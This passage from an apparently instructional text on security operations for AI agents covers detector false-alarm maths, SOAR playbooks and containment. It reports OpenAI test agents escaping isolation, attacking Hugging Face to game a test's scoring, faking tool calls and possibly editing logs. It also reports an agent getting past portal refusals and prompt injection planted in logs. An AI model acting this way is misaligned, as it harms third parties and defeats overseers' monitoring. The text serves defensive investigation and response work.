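Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose Corrin's assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 5 are attacks, and a program called a classifier labels each request as suspicious or harmless. The classifier catches 90% of attacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests (its false positive rate).

- True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a day
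- False alerts: 99,995 × 0.01 = about 1,000 a day

Only one alert in about 223 is real. Checking the alerts at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven analysts.

Now suppose that every attack matches the sequence rule and that 0.2% of harmless requests do too. The rule alone would raise 5 true alerts and 200 false ones. If Corrin alerts only when both the classifier and the rule match, the number of false alerts is:

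**harmless requests × P(sequence) × P(flag | sequence)**

The last term is the probability that the classifier flags a harmless request that already matches the sequence. If the two signals are independent, this probability is the usual 1%, and the result is 99,995 × 0.002 × 0.01, or about 2 false alerts a day.

The classifier and the sequence rule are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that has learned to flag salary data and new recipients uses the same features as the rule. If it flags 30% of the harmless requests that match the sequence, Corrin gets 60 false alerts instead of 2, although the classifier's overall false positive rate is still 1%.

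| Signal | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Sequence alone | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Both, independent | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| Both, classifier flags 30% of harmless sequences | 4.5 | 60 | 7% |
| Both, classifier flags all harmless sequences | 4.5 | 200 | 2.2% |

Before relying on the combination, Corrin can check whether the two signals are independent by running both on a month of old records and counting the requests that match both. With the rates assumed here, independent signals would give about 6.5 matches a day (4.5 attacks and 2 false alerts). If the classifier instead flags 30% of the harmless sequences, there would be about 64.5 matches a day. This difference is large enough that Corrin can tell the two cases apart without labeling the requests first.

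Requiring both signals can also miss attacks. If an attacker sends the data through a web request that the rule doesn't cover, the sequence never completes. If only three of the five daily attacks matched the sequence, and the classifier still caught 90% of those, Corrin would detect 2.7 attacks a day instead of 4.5. Corrin could instead use the classifier to rank the sequence alerts, so that an analyst still sees the lower-ranked ones later.

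Five attacks a day is high for one company. With one attack a month, the independent combination would produce about 60 false alerts for every 0.9 true ones. Nearly every alert would then be false, even if the detector worked as designed.

### What tests have measured

The 2026 tests described earlier reported high detection rates, but they included too few harmless cases to establish a false positive rate for traffic like Corrin's.

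Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records raised no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but a detector with an actual false positive rate of 2.5% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. At Corrin, a 2.5% rate would mean 2,500 false alerts a day. Supporting a rate below 0.01%, or ten false alerts a day, would take about 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

Aegis, the gate in *Auditable Agents*, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Corrin's assistant makes about 600,000 tool calls a day, so the same rate would produce about 7,200 false alarms a day. The *Hearsay* program detected false records, which is a different problem from detecting attacks. Zheng and colleagues published no false-alarm rate for their 2025 operating-system monitor.

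None of these tests measured a detector in a working security team, where analysts are tired, records arrive late and nobody knows in advance which activity is an attack. Elastic demonstrated its model-based review by replaying the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data, and its post gives no error rates for its rules. A useful field report would state how many alerts a team received, how many it confirmed, how long detection took, and which attacks the team learned about only from others.

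Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model triages the company's security telemetry and that correlating several signals revealed an intrusion. This shows that the method can work in production, but not how often the system raises false alarms or whether a simpler rule would have found the intruder sooner.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as an investigation

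The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
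| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run but advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find a serious compromise of an internal server and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 9–13 July | Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers these days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
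| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |

Seven days passed between the end of the attack and its attribution to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, the detection worked and people investigated, but they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the agents' message board when they dealt with the compromise in early July.

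OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and the report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitoring. An earlier alert would have helped only if the responders had stopped the evaluation, which they chose not to do in June.

#### How the companies found the link

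Hugging Face had more evidence about the agent's actions than about who was behind them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face staff recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside computer it had used. They matched these with the company's own platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The figure covers only the actions they could recover.

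The company used language models to analyse this volume in hours instead of days. Commercial providers' safety filters blocked the first attempts because the logs contained many real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an openly available model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Corrin would be wise to test such a model before it has an incident.

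Hugging Face's responders noticed behaviour that suggested the intruder was software rather than a person. Elastic lists examples, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and following a skilled step with a malformed command. These signs could suggest that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was.

The answer came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the company's agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and several separate details matched, so coincidence is very unlikely.

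#### From OpenAI to individual agents

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based mainly on a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers assembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and written reasoning.

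The researchers connected the sources by matching messages to the transcript actions that wrote them. They concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public.

To test how complete the transcripts were, they took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action behind each. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it, because many transcripts are missing short stretches. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of several percentage points.

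Until early July, many of OpenAI's test workloads used one shared credential for the server that hosted the message board, much as everyone at Corrin uses svc-assist, so the credential could not have identified which of those workloads took an action. The transcripts recorded only an approximate start and end time for each run, so the researchers had to estimate when each action happened. They checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

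#### What remained uncertain

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96, about 7%, the agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript shows one command although a different one ran. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler fakes or that an agent had altered its transcript afterwards.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this, stating that no observed attempt to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the researchers received, or if the companies mean different kinds of manipulation. An independent copy of the commands, recorded where the agents could not access it, could settle the question.

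The message board raises a similar problem. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had enough control over the server that they could have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues consider significant changes unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them. However, some agents also communicated elsewhere, and the researchers could not explain why a large share of the runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July.

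The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could trick it. This conclusion is better supported because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning. Written reasoning can be misleading, but here it fits the tasks the agents assigned one another before the attack.

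The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis because people could not have read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. This reliance is one of the main reasons to doubt the details of the investigation. The model missed faked tool calls that the researchers already knew about, and in one case it invented differences between two sets of data. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to a Hugging Face code repository was malicious. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

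The findings were also limited in scope because OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of the model. They state that redactions did not affect their conclusions except where noted.

### The Medicare portal: detection and notification

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its old records for other misconduct by its agents. It found that in June 2026 an agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

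Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in parliament. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June, which was still 18 June in UTC. This may explain why other reports give the earlier date. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

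The 83 days between the access and the email include two separate delays, and more followed inside the government.

| Delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Monitoring the agent while it ran |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected |
| From the email to the first person who read it | 35.5 hours | An inbox that somebody watches at all hours |
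| From the email to the prime minister's office | Nine days | A rule for when to inform senior officials |

Better detection would have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI had the information by 12 August, so the next four weeks depended on its decisions. A company that reported all 83 days as its "time to detection" would hide this difference and might buy monitoring software when it needed to fix its procedures.

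Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and promised to investigate why the government's own systems had not detected the access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying that the portal had refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. A series of refusals followed by a success also alerted Nair. If the portal logged both the refusals and the success, a sequence rule might have found the agent in June.

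OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government called the impact relatively minor but began its own forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate. This was justified because a review of the agent's records cannot reveal what those records omit. The portal's logs would provide a separate check if they still existed after 83 days. Under Corrin's 90-day limit for prompt text, an investigator who received such an email would have had one week to place a legal hold before the text was deleted.

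## Automated response through SOAR

When Priya Nair opened the alert on Wednesday morning, the payroll file had been outside the company for 16 hours. If the checks had run continuously, an alert could have appeared at about 16:31:20, five seconds before the agent's second attempt. No analyst can read an alert and act on it in five seconds, but SOAR software can start a playbook in that time.

Corrin's existing playbooks would probably not help much with an attack on an AI agent. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* notes that standard playbooks do not cover these attacks, which may require responders to revoke an agent's own credentials or retrieve its full history of prompts and responses. It advises companies to write playbooks for such attacks before the agents go live.

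### From an alert to a closed case

A playbook run has six steps, and each depends on particular fields in the records.

| Step | What the SOAR software does | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Matches the alert to a playbook and starts one run | Alert identifier, detection rule and version, trace |
| Enrichment | Looks up facts about the people, agent, file and recipient | Requester, agent, running copy, file, recipient, source document |
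| Decision | Chooses the actions or asks a person to choose | Severity, policy decisions, sensitivity label |
| Action | Sends commands to other systems | Session, running copy, token identifier, held calls, addresses, message identifier |
| Verification | Checks that each command took effect | Identifiers that the target system uses in its own log |
| Closure | Saves the verdict and lists what is still blocked or paused | Person who closed the case, times, actions not yet undone |

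The action step needs the most exact identifiers. If the record contains only "svc-assist", the playbook can revoke only that shared account. If the record also contains the token identifier tok-5518, the playbook can revoke only the authority behind Marta Lind's request. If the record identifies no credential, the playbook cannot revoke anything and should call a person instead of moving on to the next step.

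Like a tool call, a token revocation needs to be verified through a second system. The file store may still accept a revoked token, so the playbook should search the file store's log for any use of tok-5518 after the revocation.

### A playbook for the supplier's email

This playbook assumes that Corrin runs the rule continuously and has replaced svc-assist with delegated tokens.

1. *Preserve evidence.* Place a hold on all records of session s-20931, and copy the agent's current input and conversation.
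2. *Pause the agent instance.* Stop copy 14 from making new tool calls, and cancel any of the session's calls that are waiting for approval.
3. *Revoke the delegated token.* Cancel tok-5518 and every other token that the authorization server issued for the session.
4. *Block the destination.* Block the one webmail address from the first attempt and, if the agent has made a second attempt, the whole domain delmer.example.
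5. *Quarantine the email.* Remove msg-7742 from every mailbox and from the assistant's search index, and keep one copy as evidence.
6. *Inspect and restore memory.* Make shared memory read-only, find the entries that the session wrote, and remove those that came from the email.
7. *Notify the data owner.* Tell the head of payroll which file the agent opened and whether it left.

The playbook collects evidence first because later steps can destroy it. ARMO, a security vendor, says a copy of the server's disk would not contain the prompt, the retrieved documents, the sequence of tool calls or the model's outputs. Reco, another vendor, has responders export the agent's permissions and recent activity before they revoke its access. The agent keeps working while the playbook copies the evidence, so Corrin can limit this step to two seconds, after which the playbook pauses the agent even if the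 copy is incomplete.

The playbook pauses the agent before revoking its token because an agent that suddenly loses its token may look for a way around the refusal. But the pause depends on the harness, which could be faulty or hijacked, so the playbook also revokes the token at a separate server. Cancelling held calls is equally important because, if the second attempt were already waiting at the gateway, Owen Pryce could still release it from his phone after the agent had stopped.

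The same email may have reached other employees. Blocking the destination takes one command and protects all of them at once, while searching every mailbox takes minutes. The playbook must copy the domain from the record, because an analyst typing it by hand could easily block Delmar instead.

Cleaning the agent's memory has to wait until the email is gone, or another session could read the email and write the same entry again. Making the store read-only follows Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), which recommends this for the database where an agent keeps its searchable text. Restoring the whole memory from Monday's backup would be quicker than removing individual entries, but it would delete everything the finance team had legitimately saved on Tuesday.

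Notification comes last so that the message can contain facts, but it needs its own deadline, such as one hour, in case the memory check takes too long. Corrin's record identifies the owner of the agent but not the owner of the payroll file, so the playbook has to look up the file's owner in the file store.

If Nair had started the same playbook at 08:40 on Wednesday, there would have been nothing left for the second and third steps to stop. In that case, she should have notified the head of payroll first, because the employees whose salaries had leaked would already have gone a night without knowing.

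### How far each response reaches

| Response | Work it stops | How to undo it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one tool call | One action | Allow the call | The agent, which may try another route |
| End one session | Lind's request | She starts again | Other sessions that read the same email |
| Pause one running copy | Every session on copy 14 | Resume the copy | The other 39 copies |
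| Disable one agent | The assistant, for all 5,000 users | Enable it and repeat any scheduled runs | Corrin's other agents |
| Disable every agent that uses one model or connector | The assistant, the purchasing agent and the nightly price check | Enable and test each agent | Ordinary programs that use the same connector |

Some products can act at the top of this table. Microsoft describes a monitor for agents on employees' computers that inspects each tool call before it runs. Zenity, a vendor, describes switches that turn off a single function, such as issuing refunds, while the rest of the agent keeps working. Corrin could use such a switch to block all outgoing attachments while still letting the assistant summarise mail.

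Microsoft's identity system lets an administrator create many agents from one template, called a blueprint, and disable them all together. Microsoft's example is a sales assistant with separate copies for different regions and kinds of customer. A blueprint can also serve several organisations. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports a new warning that disabling a blueprint globally can break agents in other organisations.

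Corrin should base the scope of the response on where the fault is. For a single malicious email, Corrin should end the sessions that read it. If the mail connector itself leaks data, ending individual sessions won't stop the leak, so disabling every agent that uses the connector is justified.

An administrator can re-enable a disabled identity but cannot always restore a deleted one. According to Microsoft, nobody can restore a deleted blueprint after 30 days, so a playbook should disable agents and leave deletion to people. However, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents under generic application accounts, which are harder to recognise as agents. A containment measure that lasts too long could therefore make the next incident harder to investigate.

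#### Why disabling the user may not stop the agent

Responders to a conventional break-in often disable the user's account first. Disabling Lind's account on Tuesday would not have stopped an agent that used svc-assist, because the agent did not sign in as her. An agent with delegated tokens could have kept working until its existing tokens expired, and a refresh token might have let it obtain more. Microsoft's policy for preventing people from signing in to agents also does not affect autonomous agents or calls between agents.

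Access can also continue in another company's cloud after an account is disabled. When an attacker uses a stolen Microsoft account to enter AWS, Microsoft disables the account and separately revokes the AWS session. Corrin's playbook needs the identifier of each session in another cloud. Lind is a witness in this case, so locking her out would mainly make it harder for Nair to ask her what she had requested.

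#### Why stopping halfway can cause damage

Suppose one of Corrin's agents is moving forty purchase orders to a new supplier number. For each, it deletes the old order and then creates a replacement. If a playbook stops the agent after it deletes the twentieth order but before it creates the replacement, nineteen orders have moved, twenty have not, and one no longer exists. Restarting the task from the beginning could create nineteen duplicates.

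The best remedy is a tool that replaces an order in one call, which either succeeds or changes nothing. If no such tool exists, the harness can give related calls a shared group identifier and log when the group is complete. The playbook can then let an agent finish its current group before pausing it, or give a person a list of the unfinished groups. If the agent is sending data out of the company, the playbook should pause it immediately, because a missing purchase order is easier to repair than a leak.

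### Automatic or approved

Speed is the main argument for letting a playbook run without human approval. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, estimates from other organisations' research that AI attacks take over accounts and spread through a network about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. Microsoft describes an attack on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft's software correlated two alerts, chose a response and disconnected the computer from the network. This took 128 seconds from the first detection and required no action from QNET staff.

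A response that slow, starting from an alert at 16:31:20, would have finished at 16:33:28, twelve seconds before Pryce approved the second email. It would have succeeded only because the filter was holding the call; otherwise, the file would have left at about 16:31:25. Automated response is therefore no substitute for a gateway that can stop an action before it happens. Some detections come too late for any response to prevent the action. Microsoft, for example, describes its six risk signals for agent identities as "offline", which means that the software calculates them after the event.

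The first reason to require human approval is false alarms. Microsoft says its software isolates a device only at a confidence level it keeps at 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred would hit a healthy computer. That is a vendor's figure for a mature product. Corrin's combined detector might produce 2 or 60 false alerts a day, depending on how independent its signals are. Even 60 a day would interrupt only 0.06% of requests if each alert paused one session, but 2 a day would stop the work of 5,000 people twice if each disabled the assistant. A company can therefore automate narrow actions with a mediocre detector, but would need an extremely good one to automate broad actions.

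Attackers can also provoke the automated response, and even a perfect detector would not prevent this. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) defines an attack in which someone deliberately triggers high-confidence detections so that the defending system shuts off the company's own access. Enriquez tested it on Microsoft's automatic containment in a network with 18 accounts. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the software disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on, and that they can exclude chosen users and devices and reverse its actions.

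The test involved one product in a laboratory, and Enriquez simulated hostile activity under many identities, which an outsider would first have to control. Provoking an automated response could take much less effort with AI agents. An attacker could send the white text to 200 Corrin employees and wait for their assistants to read it. Every alert would be correct, but a playbook that disabled the assistant after the tenth alert would cause the outage the attacker wanted.

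The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* recommends that autonomous AI actions in security work be narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and that a person approve those with a high impact. By that test, Corrin can automate the first five steps of its playbook if each block or quarantine applies to one address, domain or message. Removing memory entries needs approval because the same guidance asks for it before any rollback of data. Disabling the whole assistant also needs approval.

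Corrin should add two limits. After, say, twenty automatic pauses in an hour, the software should alert a person and wait before taking any broader action. An automatic pause should also expire only after somebody has had a chance to review it. QNET's isolation had a built-in release, which prevents a forgotten response from blocking work for days. But Corrin has no night shift, so a four-hour limit would have released the agent at 20:31, twelve hours before Nair arrived.

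These choices require people from outside the security team. The 2025 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assigns engineers to design the automation, developers to assess its effects on in-house software, and legal or risk specialists to consider the consequences. It also warns that an expensive SOAR system may sit unused if staff distrust automated responses.

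### When an AI system triages the alerts

Some playbooks now let an AI system make the decision. In Google's *Agentic Automation*, an agent investigates an alert and returns a verdict and a confidence level. A company can set the playbook to take steps such as isolating a computer after a "true positive", close the alert after a high-confidence "false positive", and send lower-confidence false positives to an analyst. If the agent fails, the playbook can either stop or skip the agent's step and continue. A company that chooses to skip must make sure that an alert without a verdict reaches a person.

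Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents investigate alerts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. For each alert, the agent had to decide what to search for and then close or escalate the alert. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

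The agents often took an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But a search can also return nothing because a field was renamed or a collector broke. Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong.

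The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, with stricter requirements for closing an alert than for escalating it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. However, two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attacks. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, which further weakens the result. Their findings about the five simpler designs are more useful because those designs failed on a task that a fixed rule could almost have solved.

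#### Text in the logs that resembles instructions

An AI system that reads security records also reads whatever attackers have written in them. Anyone who can contact a public server can choose some of the text it logs, such as the web address they request. At Corrin, a triage agent that opened the stored input of the 16:31:10 model call would read the white text.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that such text could change a model's verdicts, summaries and recommendations. Their strongest defence more than halved the attacks' average success rate but did not bring it to zero. They tested one small, older model on artificial logs, so the rates may not apply to current products. Misled summaries usually left out the attack or played it down without calling the event harmless, so a filter that looks for the word "harmless" would miss them. This pattern is worth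 checking for in other systems.

The software can combine several defences. It can keep logged text apart from the model's instructions and mark which fields an outsider could have written. It can show the model structured facts first, such as the denial and the new recipient, and the raw text only when necessary. It can require the model to cite the records that support a dismissal, and reject the dismissal if every cited record contains text the attacker could have chosen. None of these defences is reliable alone, so the triage agent should have no credentials for changing other systems and no power to close a serious alert. Corrin can let it rank alerts and prepare Nair's case file, while the playbook's automatic steps depend on the sequence rule.

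### Recording what the response system did

A SOAR system can automatically revoke credentials and remove email from every mailbox, so it needs the same kind of audit record as the agents it stops. Enriquez recounts a 2025 incident in which Microsoft's software responded to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several devices. Analysts did not realise that these changes were automatic, mistook them for a spreading attack and declared an emergency.

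The entry for the third step of Corrin's playbook could look like this:

```json
{
  "record": "response_action",
  "run": "run-311", "playbook": "agent-data-out", "version": 4,
  "alert": "al-2207", "trace": "6c0d...",
  "action": "revoke_token",
  "target": {"session": "s-20931", "token": "tok-5518"},
  "performed_by": "soar/playbook-engine",
  "authority": "preapproved:response-policy-12",
  "state_before": "active",
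  "requested": "2026-09-15T16:31:23Z",
  "confirmed": {"by": "authorization-server", "id": "as-7714",
                "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:24Z"},
  "undo": "issue a new token after review"
}
```

The "performed_by" field has to be specific. Microsoft lists the type of each automatic action and the alert that triggered it, but its "Performed by" column contains "Attack Disruption" for two different features, so an analyst would need another field to tell which one had restricted an account. If a person approves an action, the entry should also include what the approval screen displayed, as it should for Pryce. If an AI system supplied the verdict, the entry must include the model's version, its input and the records it cited.

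The "state_before" field lets Nair undo an action correctly. Suppose an administrator disabled a purchasing agent on Monday, and a playbook disabled it again on Tuesday for a different reason. Without a record of the earlier state, closing Tuesday's case would switch on an agent that the administrator meant to keep off.

The SOAR system should write these entries to a store where it cannot edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations consider keeping the SIEM in an isolated part of the network that accepts only incoming logs, but notes that a SOAR system there may be unable to reach the systems it must act on. Corrin could keep the records in the isolated part and run the SOAR system outside it, with permission to carry out only the actions in its playbooks.

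Before letting the playbook act, Corrin can run it in observe-only mode, much as Microsoft recommends for its policies that block agents. Corrin can then use the copied supplier-email records to check that the playbook selects copy 14, tok-5518 and the right domain. That test will not show whether the pause works, so Corrin also needs an exercise in which the playbook pauses a real test agent halfway through a task and someone has to repair the interrupted work.
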